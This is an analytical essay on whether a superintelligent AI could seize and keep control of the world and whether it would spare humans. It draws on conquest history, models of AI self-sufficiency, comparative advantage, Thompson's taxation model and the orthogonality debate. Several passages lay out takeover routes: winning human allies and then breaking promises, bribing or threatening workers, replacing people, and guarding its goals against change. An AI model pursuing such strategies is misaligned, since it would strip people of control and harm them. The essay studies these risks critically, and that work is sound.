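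The thought experiment therefore gives a good reason to prefer several AIs only if their faults differ, an aligned minority can make a difference, and conflict is rare. None of these conditions seems impossible, and people could try to bring them about, for example by encouraging different training methods and strengthening defences. But having many AIs does not guarantee any of them.

### Naam's case for a plural world

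In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares two visions of a safe future. In one, the most trustworthy people build a single, extremely powerful AI, and safety depends on their getting the design right. In the other, which Naam prefers, almost everyone has access to powerful AIs, and safety comes from billions of people being able to check one another and recover from mistakes.

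Naam expects accidents and malicious use in a world with several powers. But he points out that the printing press, the internet and mobile phones also brought problems and still improved people's lives overall. Some of the worst catastrophes of the past century came from concentrating too much power in one person, government or group. Naam argues that the danger of concentrated power is supported by more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI rests mostly on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton.

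His warning about tyranny is persuasive, and a singleton would be worse than any past dictatorship in one respect, because no free country would be left to help its victims. The argument from earlier technologies is weaker, because a printing press cannot copy itself or make plans, and nobody could use one to kill a million people in a week. In a comment on Naam's essay, a reader named Rod Deyo asks us to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Governments have tried to keep such weapons scarce because one user can do so much harm, and widespread access to AI could make some of them easier to build.

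Spreading AI widely may not spread power. A million people with weak models would have much less power than one company with a far better model and most of the world's chips. If everyone hands over important decisions to AIs, people may have very little power even if it is spread across many machines.

People in a world with several powers could come to want a single power in charge. Matolcsi imagines a small country such as Eritrea using AI to develop biological weapons. Superintelligent machines might protect everyone else, but only if people lived in bunkers or let the machines put microscopic robots into their bodies. He expects voters to ask instead why nobody stops Eritrea from building the weapons. Stopping such programs might require surveillance of every country and a power strong enough to enforce it.

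## Whether a dominant system would need anyone else

A human government strong enough to police every country would need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Premise 4 is that a dominant AI could do without such help, both while taking control and afterwards.

An AI might depend on others in three ways. It might need allies to defeat its rivals. Once it had won, it would need producers to supply it with electricity and chips. If it handed work to other AIs, it would need them to stay loyal. People would have some bargaining power over an AI that needed them as allies or producers. Even if people had nothing to offer an AI, the risk of disloyalty could restrain it, because it might avoid creating subordinates.

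### Hanson on the division of labour

Hanson (1999) argues in *Dreams of Autarky* that futurists tend to exaggerate how self-sufficient new technologies will be. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that produced nearly everything they used. Today a product may contain parts from several distant places, where specialists keep getting better at their share of the work. Hanson credits this worldwide division of labour with making people rich, and suspects that futurists overlook it because human minds evolved in small tribes.

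One of his examples is a machine the size of a refrigerator that could manufacture anything, including copies of itself. When he wrote, manufacturing accounted for about 15 per cent of economic output, and manufacturing equipment for only about 5 per cent. Nanotechnology, the control of matter atom by atom, was expected to make only the equipment cheap. The machine would also have to take over the rest of the work, such as checking quality, handling waste and recovering from errors.

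Hanson applies the same reasoning to a "local singularity", in which a small group advances so quickly that it outgrows everyone else and takes over. The group would need a technology powerful enough to conquer the world, and it would have to be able to keep improving that technology without anyone else's advances. Hanson knew of no such technology. Designing smaller chips, for example, keeps getting harder, and progress continues because a richer world can spend more on the problem.

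He also expected software to become much smarter than people collectively long before any single program could pass as human in conversation. Large language models have proved him wrong about that. But they also illustrate his main point, because they learned from the writing of a vast number of people and run on chips from one of the world's most specialised industries.

The usual reply is that an AI could divide labour among copies of itself. One copy could learn to design chips while others learned law, logistics or medicine. This reply is strong for intellectual work but weaker for physical work, because copying a program does not copy a mine or a chip factory. The copies would also start with the same knowledge, so they would still have to learn whatever human specialists know but have never written down.

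An AI could also remain part of the world economy. When Hanson reposted parts of the essay during his debate with Yudkowsky, a reader pointed out that a company such as Google can use everyone else's advances without sharing all of its own. An AI could do the same, and if it later seized the world's mines and factories, it would have the whole division of labour at its disposal. An AI at the centre of the economy could therefore be very strong, even though Hanson gives good reason to think that an isolated one would be weak.

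### Allies in the age of conquest

Small forces have sometimes conquered much larger societies by finding allies within them. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo describes three cases from the early sixteenth century.

| Leader | Own force | Target | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 men at first, 1,000 at the end | Aztec Empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors |
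| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Inca Empire, which was larger still | Some Inca generals, and emperors who ruled as puppets |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Allies from local conflicts |

According to Kokotajlo, the invaders' weapons and ships were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so, and Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. He thinks the invaders' other advantage was experience, which made them good at winning allies, taking hostages, and judging which promises they could get away with breaking. He infers that an AI could take over without vastly superior technology. It might advise one side in a human conflict, help that side win, and end up as the real ruler.

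Cortés's Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the army that took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, according to the historian Matthew Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). In a battle in late June 1521, the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, roughly a tenth of the company. Tens of thousands of their allies then went home, and came back in July once the defenders were retreating.

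The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that it provided tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, food, a refuge and knowledge of the country. He considers the conquest impossible without such allies. The Tlaxcalans joined for their own reasons and misjudged what would follow. A dominant city in central Mexico normally taxed its subjects but left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain meant to rule directly. Tlaxcala secured partial self-government for the rest of the century, but Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

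Cortés did not have to be stronger than everyone in Mexico combined, so an AI might need a smaller lead than premise 2 of the AI argument requires. But he could not have won without cooperation, contrary to premise 4. An AI that relied on human allies would have to offer them something, and they might desert it after a defeat.

The Spaniards' need for allies did not protect those allies. Restall writes that when Tenochtitlán fell, Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, were poised to dominate the region, and the thousand Spaniards were far from controlling it. Campaigns went on for another 26 years, and native soldiers still outnumbered the Spaniards they fought beside. The allies had decades in which they might have united against the Spaniards, but they had rivalries among themselves. Knowing the outcome might make people today more careful, but a government that feared a rival government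 more than it feared an AI could still ally with the AI, as Tlaxcala did with the Spaniards.

Three successes are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. Disease also played a part, though its importance is disputed. Smallpox killed people on all sides in Mexico, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Afonso had no help from disease, but he wanted only ports, not whole empires.

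### Chips, power and human labour

An AI that won with the help of allies would still have to keep itself running. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed counting a population of AIs as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to maintain power stations, cables and data centres. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Cotra says that today's AIs clearly cannot do all this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she guesses that sustaining them takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to work out the number properly.

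Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Their main disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mostly because of their software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can heal, while a robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He has also seen simpler machines spread slowly. Six years after he wrote about a small delivery robot that already worked well, its maker had grown but the robots were still not everywhere.

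Some arithmetic shows why both forecasts are possible. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, which Cotra says is about the present rate, and double their output every year. If none wore out, there would be about 10 million after ten years, and the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. So Cotra's date is plausible if the robots are good enough to replace people and production starts doubling now. If useful robots are still ten years away, or each lasts only a few weeks, the same growth would take much longer to make a difference.

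Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong commercial reason to train AIs on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest through experiments. Her answer is more convincing for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for the thousands of smaller suppliers behind them, where the profit from automation may be small.

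Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how AIs' dependence on people might end in stages. At first, AIs direct human workers and make them more productive. Later, robots replace the workers and run factories by themselves. AI systems show early signs of the necessary skills. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reports that language models can fly drones and control robot arms, and that other systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Cotra also mentions that superintelligent AIs might bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory research and developing tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves.

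For now, an AI that lost all its human workers would run out of electricity, and later out of working chips. This gives a rational AI a reason not to kill everyone, but it does not give people the power to stop it from ruling. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society through workers with cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them.

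Those workers' power would depend on how many the AI needed and whether they could act together. Tens of millions of people in mines, ports and power stations could bring it to a halt by refusing to work, although they would lose their own electricity too. If it needed only a few thousand, it could bribe or threaten them, or find willing helpers. It could also have people build the robots that would replace them. Any promises it made during this period would be hard to enforce once it no longer needed anyone's work.

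### Whether an AI could trust its own creations

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an AI might hold itself back because it faces the same problem people have with AI. His example, taken from Bostrom, is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes over all the world's resources to make more of them.

Gans, an economist, starts with a "jungle" economy in which the strong simply take from the weak. People have strengths (s) that range from 0 to 1, and a person of strength s owns resources f(s). The AI begins with no strength, but it can acquire strength y at a cost c(y) and then take everything that weaker people own. It chooses y to maximise

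∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y).

The integral is what the AI takes, and c(y) is what it spends on becoming strong enough to take it. If each increase in strength brings in more than the AI spends on it, the AI keeps building strength until it is stronger than everyone else and owns everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that an AI that wants more power must therefore employ one that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would soon be stronger than the AI that switched it on, and it would take the paperclip AI's resources for its own purposes, ending paperclip production. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would leave the specialist switched off. It could still use research AIs, which do not gain power themselves, and it would get its materials by trading with people.

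The paperclip AI might try to design a specialist that handed everything over and then stopped. Gans doubts this would work. The specialist could never be certain that it had finished or that nobody would need it again, so it might go on gathering power. By then the paperclip AI would be too weak to stop it.

Gans's conclusion depends on the specialist being certain to take over. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to make 100 paperclips if it leaves the specialist off, 1,000 if it switches on a specialist that stays loyal, and none if the specialist rebels. It should switch the specialist on if it thinks the chance of loyalty is above 10 per cent. A superintelligence might also be much better than people at checking another AI's goals. Gans's economy also starts with only one AI, and if there were several, one that held back might lose to a less cautious rival.

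An AI could also avoid the problem by using exact copies of itself. If its goal is to make as many paperclips exist as possible, every copy has the same goal, and it does not matter which copy holds the resources. This would not work if each copy's main goal were its own survival or its own share of the resources.

Exact copies give an AI more workers, but none more capable than itself. To get better at conquest, it would have to change some of the copies, and the changes might alter their goals. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether an AI could improve itself and keep its original goals, and he accepts that the danger returns if it could. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect restraint from an AI that would have to become much more capable before it could take over, but little reason to expect it from one that is already capable enough and needs only more copies.

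### What comparative advantage promises

Many people hope that a superintelligence would find it worth trading with humans, even if it were better than them at everything. This hope rests on comparative advantage, the economic result that two parties can both gain from trade even then. The economist David Ricardo made the idea famous in the nineteenth century.

Suppose there are two goods, A and B.

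| | A per hour | B per hour | What one B costs to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 500 | 2 A |
| Person | 2 | 4 | ½ A |

The AI is better at making both A and B, but it gives up two A for every B it makes, while the person gives up only half an A. If they trade one A for one B, the person can spend an hour making 4 B and sell them for 4 A, instead of making 2 A in that hour. The AI would have had to give up 8 A to make those 4 B itself, so it saves 4 A by buying them for 4 A.

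Both gain from the trade, but the AI's gain is tiny. It makes 4 A in about 14 seconds, so that is all the time it saves from an hour of the person's work. If arranging the deal and checking the goods took the AI longer than that, it would do better not to trade.

The example also leaves out the land and energy needed to keep the person alive. Suppose the AI could use them to make 50 A in the same hour. It would then gain 50 A by taking them, but only 4 A by trading, or 8 A by enslaving the person and keeping all 4 B. Trade would no longer protect the person. The theory of comparative advantage is still correct, but it only compares trading with not trading, and the AI could also take what the person owns.

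*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a similar example of the same problem. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the AI saves 10 joules. But the AI could have made 2,000 hamburgers with the 10,000 joules the person used.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that Ricardo's law does not imply that horses will escape the glue factory once cars arrive. He also thinks it does not imply that Europeans who reached a new continent would get richer by trading peacefully with the people there than by taking their land, because the land could be worth more than the labour.

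People don't usually kill their trading partners to take their land, partly because of laws and morals and partly because the victims and their friends would fight back. An AI weak enough for people to punish would face the same risks. The danger comes when an AI is able to take what others have and would gain more by taking it than by trading.

### Thompson's model

Thompson asks when taking everything would be against an AI's interests. In his model, a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc, which people own, and it can buy or steal it. He begins with a world where people can punish the AI and then removes their advantages one at a time.

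If an AI stole, people might fine it, cut its electricity or take away its internet access. If the punishment is harsh enough, the AI does better by trading than by stealing. But the threat works only if the AI believes people would carry it out, and they would do so only if punishing the theft harmed them less than putting up with it. Thompson adds that people might reasonably tolerate some minor thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

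Next, he supposes that the local AI is too strong to punish, but that people can move some of their production to the territory of an equally strong rival. To keep them from leaving, a sufficiently patient AI "skims", taking only part of what they make.

For the case where people have nowhere to go, Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an encompassing interest. A ruler with a secure monopoly has a stake in what its subjects produce, which gives it a reason not to take everything. If it takes everything this year, people will have less ability and less reason to produce next year.

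Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything at once, T what it gets in each period by taxing people moderately, and s what it can take in each later period after it has ruined them. The discount factor δ is the value it places on a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. It prefers taxation if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With made-up values of 100 for S, 40 for T and 10 for s, the AI taxes people if δ is at least two thirds. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would value endless taxation at 400 and theft at 190, so it would tax. A less patient AI with a δ of 0.5 would value taxation at 80 and theft at 110, so it would steal. The same inequality determines whether an AI with rivals taxes or steals.

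Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax rate, if that encouraged people to produce more. He argues that, for the same reason, a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that increased their output. This offers some protection against pointless cruelty, but it is still far from a good future.

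In the last and bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in the future. Thompson's answer is trade on credit, an idea he borrows from a study of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People can choose to produce only enough to live on, which leaves hardly anything worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and people then make the zinc to settle the debt. The AI will do this if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If the trade is worth 20 to it and ignoring people is worth 15, it must value a later gain at three quarters or more of the same gain now. Otherwise it ignores people, and they stay poor.

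Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, can happen only if three conditions hold at once: people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave for a rival, and the AI cares too little about the future.

His model gives good reason to doubt that great power and bad goals must lead straight to extinction. Stationary rulers have often taxed people they could have robbed, largely for the reasons he gives. But in all his cases without sanctions, people are safe only because they keep producing something the AI wants.

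### When replacing people is cheaper

Thompson explains this assumption in a footnote about comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but it would leave that work to them because it would have more valuable uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering.

This would be a good reason if the AI had a fixed amount of processing power. A human expert has only so many hours in a day, and so gains by leaving routine work to someone else. A commenter on *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* objects that an AI is not limited in this way, because it can build more computers and robots if it needs more workers. It would then have to compare the cost of a machine that makes zinc with the cost of a person who does.

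*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages settle at the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work, which need not be zero. Restrepo allows that some work may remain exclusively human, but that work is not essential to growth, so people could not gain much bargaining power by refusing to do it.

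Such wages might not be enough to live on. If machines needed the land and energy that people use for food and warmth, they could push up the price of land and energy. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* reports that Noah Smith, who argues from comparative advantage that people will keep their jobs, accepts that competition for a scarce resource such as energy could defeat his argument.

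Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, offers a way to tell when Thompson's assumption would fail, which is to consider how an industry's output would change if all the people in it stopped work. In every major industry so far, output would fall to zero. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce some output, "parity" when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner can only slow a chess program down.

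Before an AI achieves supremacy, an encompassing interest protects people, since a ruler that harmed them would reduce its own income. After supremacy, the same interest would endanger them, because an AI that wanted only output would gain by replacing them as workers and, if it had a use for the land, by removing them from it.

Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but it could then endanger them, because an AI that cared more about the future would be willing to invest more in replacing them. Suppose again that the AI can collect 40 a year by taxing people, but that machines on the same land would produce 50. Replacing everyone would bring in an extra 10 every year, after an initial cost. The AI would pay up to 100 to do this with a δ of 0.9, and up to 1,000 with a δ of 0.99. An impatient AI might therefore decide that replacing people wasn't worth the cost.

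Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He says it would have little reason to steal, and that people might be able to pay it to limit harmful side effects such as pollution. But self-sufficiency only means not needing human labour, so the AI could still want zinc, land and sunlight. It is also hard to see what people could pay it with if it could make everything they make at lower cost.

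His three conditions are therefore incomplete. Effective sanctions would protect people whether or not they were useful, but the other protections work only if people remain worth more to the AI than whatever could replace them. They probably are today, when AI depends on millions of workers. That may remain true for decades if Lee is right about robots, or it could stop being true within ten years if Cotra is right.

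### Bees, ants and sunlight

Many powerful animals leave weaker ones alone or even help them. People could wipe out bees but protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys and rarely attack the monkeys' young, apparently because rodents are easier to catch when the monkeys are around. Species with nothing to offer each other often keep apart, as people and jellyfish mostly do. On this view, a superintelligence would probably find some use for people or ignore them. Even if it had no use for them now, it might keep them in case they became useful later.

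Bees are safe as long as nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate crops. The wolves gain more from the monkeys' company than they would from eating a few of the young. In both cases trade is worth more than the alternative, so the examples show that mutual benefit is possible, but not that it would last between people and AIs. Counting the species that people leave alone is also misleading, because most of them don't occupy anything people want. Many rainforest species have died out because people wanted the land, although hardly anyone wished the animals harm.

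The example of ants doesn't clearly support either side. AI Impacts estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, which is less than a human cleaner would charge for an hour. People don't hire ants, but that may be mostly because they can't explain the job to them or agree on a price. AIs and people can talk to each other, so a superintelligence could at least make people an offer. But it would do so only if it valued their work more than the resources needed to keep them alive.

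Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would not spare people just because doing so would take very little of the solar system's resources. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he does not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

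Yudkowsky is equally doubtful that people could buy the sunlight. A billionaire would pay $77 for something only if it were worth $77 to him and he couldn't get it for less elsewhere. Likewise, people would have to offer the AI something worth more to it than the sunlight that falls on Earth, which it could use to run its own machines.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects small gains from trade to keep people safe. But an AI might still give the sunlight away, as some rich people give money to strangers. If it cared about people even slightly, it might accept such a small loss, but for moral reasons and not because it needed them.

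## Whether understanding others means caring about them

A superintelligence would give up some sunlight for people's sake only if it cared about them. Many people expect that it would care, because they think such an intelligent mind would recognize what people are worth. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe a similar unspoken assumption that AI in general will become more moral as it performs better. Premise 5 of the argument for AI dominance contradicts this.

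To say that an AI "understands the value of others" can mean four different things:

1. It knows what others want.
2. It sees that they are useful to it.
3. It judges that they matter morally.
4. That judgement moves it to treat them well.

Intelligence very likely brings knowledge of what others want. An AI that has to persuade, bargain with or deceive people must predict what they will do, and it can do this much better if it knows their wishes and moral beliefs. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence would have the primitive grasp of morality found in old stories about AI, where machines often take instructions too literally. The paper reports an exchange in which a language model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and gave the right moral reasons. But knowing what people want does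 not make anyone kind, since a kidnapper also knows how much parents love their child and uses that knowledge against them.

An intelligent AI would also notice if people were useful to it. That would protect them only until it found a cheaper replacement.

Moral judgement is harder to get from intelligence alone. An atheist historian can explain what medieval Christians considered a sin without believing in sin. An AI could likewise answer every question in an ethics exam while treating the answers as facts about human opinion. It could judge for itself that people matter only if there were moral truths it could discover or if its own values already included concern for people.

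Even a sincere judgement might not change what the AI does, since people often do things they believe are wrong. The AI would have to want to act on its judgement, and want that more than anything it could gain by ignoring people.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the standard case against relying on a machine's intelligence to make it good. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph. Nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent, including a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

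The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end, without implying wisdom. He separates it from rationality because some philosophers think a fully rational person could not have certain preferences. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

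The blog essay *the domain of orthogonality* replies that this depends on what he is planning. If he wanted to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he would do very badly, because he would keep moving his pain to Tuesdays. So a blind spot can make someone bad at pursuing particular goals. This is a fair correction, but an AI that cared only about counting sand could still be very good at it despite a blind spot about morality.

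The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, learning that people matter would not motivate an AI that had no desire to do what is right. Bostrom adds that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The AI might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become superintelligent without ever forming such beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires.

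### What is possible and what is likely

Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be hard in practice. The thesis is easy to mistake for a forecast, but the claim that people will probably build a superintelligence with bad goals is much stronger. The claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated, so that a superintelligence's goals are effectively random, is stronger still. The name may encourage this last reading, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

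The goals of actual AIs depend on what developers want and what their training methods produce, so not every possible goal is equally likely. Similarly, a manufacturer could paint a car almost any colour, but most cars are white, black or grey because buyers choose those colours. If only ten of a million possible goals were safe for people, a goal chosen at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being safe, but the chance for an actual AI could be higher or lower.

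*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more carefully, as the claim that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or a dislike of power. That is enough to answer someone who thinks a superintelligence would have to be good. But premise 5 is about the AI that gets ahead, so showing that the premise is probable also requires evidence about the AIs that people are likely to build.

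Bostrom predicted that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. He wrote this before developers began training AI on enormous amounts of human writing. His prediction does not follow from the orthogonality thesis.

### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

The usual illustration of the thesis is the paperclip maximiser, a paperclip-making AI that Gans borrowed from Bostrom. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* traces it to a 2003 paper. In the usual telling, the AI turns everything into paperclips, including people. The obvious objection is that an AI this clever would realise that its goal is silly.

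In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is its current goal, so it works out which choice would lead to more paperclips. If it expects a trillion from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it keeps its goal. It may understand the case for ecosystems as well as any ecologist does, but that understanding gives it no reason to switch.

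An AI can sometimes have reason to give up its own goal. Häggström describes a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its own goal. If it agrees, the captor promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so produces more paperclips.

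Bostrom suggests that an AI might miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its promises. To fix this, it could make keeping promises one of its final goals and let others inspect it to confirm the change. An AI surrounded by equals might become trustworthy this way, but one that had already defeated everybody would have no one left to reassure. This therefore gives little protection against a singleton unless the AI makes the change before it wins.

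The tendency to keep one's goals would protect good values as well as bad ones. The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya makes this point in *Against Coercion* (2026) with an imaginary "Psychopathy Pill". Anyone who takes it stops caring about babies and may start to enjoy killing them. People who care about babies would refuse the pill, even if offered a reward and promised no consequences. An AI that cared about people and could edit its own code might likewise refuse to delete that concern. Sekatskaya thinks this would work only if the values were the AI's own, not rules it followed under threat.

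Much then depends on what the AI cares about when it becomes able to protect its goals from change. The paperclip maximiser and the person who refuses the pill both reason well but reach opposite results because they start with different values.

### Clever people without a conscience

Some people may understand morality without caring about it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung describes an "amoralist", such as a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good ethical advice but feels no wish to follow it. He says psychopaths might be real examples. He concludes that a superintelligence could be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do and still not care about doing it.

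Psychopaths may also be evidence for the other side. Dung reports that the philosopher Peter Railton cites research on their cognitive deficits. Railton suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, an AI that became very good at solving problems would normally acquire moral abilities along the way, and removing them might damage its other abilities.

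Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, but not from skill at moral reasoning. This is a good reply if Railton's moral abilities only involve recognising what is right. But someone who "responds" to another person's pain usually does more than notice it. If learning did tie intelligence to that kind of response, a superintelligence with no concern for others would still be possible, but people would be less likely to build one by accident.

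A simpler argument is that cleverer people seem to reason better about morality. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. The Nobel Prize-winning physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark were worse exceptions, as both were enthusiastic Nazis. Many other scientists had reasons to oppose the regime that had little to do with intelligence, such as being Jewish. All these scientists also grew up among other people, so even a strong pattern among them would be weak evidence about a machine without a human childhood.

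### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that those who warn about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two ways. They reconstruct the usual argument as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
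3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about losing control requires general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis requires instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without questioning it. But then the conclusion does not follow, because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

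The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same in both premises, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning. If it means general intelligence in both, they doubt that it is compatible with every goal. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could realize that there are better ways to spend a life.

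If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon doubt that people would lose control. AlphaGo and AlphaZero play board games far better than any human, but they are not a threat, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A chess computer would become dangerous only if it could step outside this "frame" and notice that it has a power supply and an opponent with weaknesses. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could do this would not also ask whether chess was worth so much trouble.

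Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary improved Go program. People who fear AI expect such a program to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even to conclude that it should kill everyone to improve its chances. But they don't expect it to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. The line between the thoughts it can and cannot have seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

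Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting, but then human extinction would be bad only by some people's standards. Or they could say that the machine sees what is right but lacks the motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon ask whether that is possible, and whether a machine without motivation would be dangerous. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument of this kind, but admit they may have missed something. They also accept that a merely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

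### Häggström's reply

Häggström considers four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, but he rules this out because it would fall short of human abilities. It might change its goals and then not act on the new ones, but he rules this out too, because in AI a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. It might be able to reflect on its goals but never do so, which he leaves open. Or it might reflect and decide to keep its goal, as the paperclip maximiser does.

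He also distinguishes two senses in which a thought might be "accessible" to a machine: the machine can consider it, or the machine may come to believe it. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone is bad, because it can consider anything that people can, but it may not conclude that killing everyone is bad. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone would not affect the number of wins, then the claim that killing everyone is bad is false. If "bad" means "causing more suffering than pleasure", the program can agree that killing everyone is bad and still do it, because it cares only about Go.

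This reply succeeds on the main point. "I cannot win if I am turned off" follows from the goal of winning and some facts about electricity, but no number of facts combined with that goal would imply "I should keep my promises even if I lose." So the line is not arbitrary, because it separates thoughts that serve the program's goal from thoughts that do not.

One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports Häggström. They point out that an adult playing chess with a young child may decide to let the child win. The adult can set aside the goal of winning because they already care whether the child has fun. A machine that cared only about winning could also think about the child's feelings, but it would have no reason to lose.

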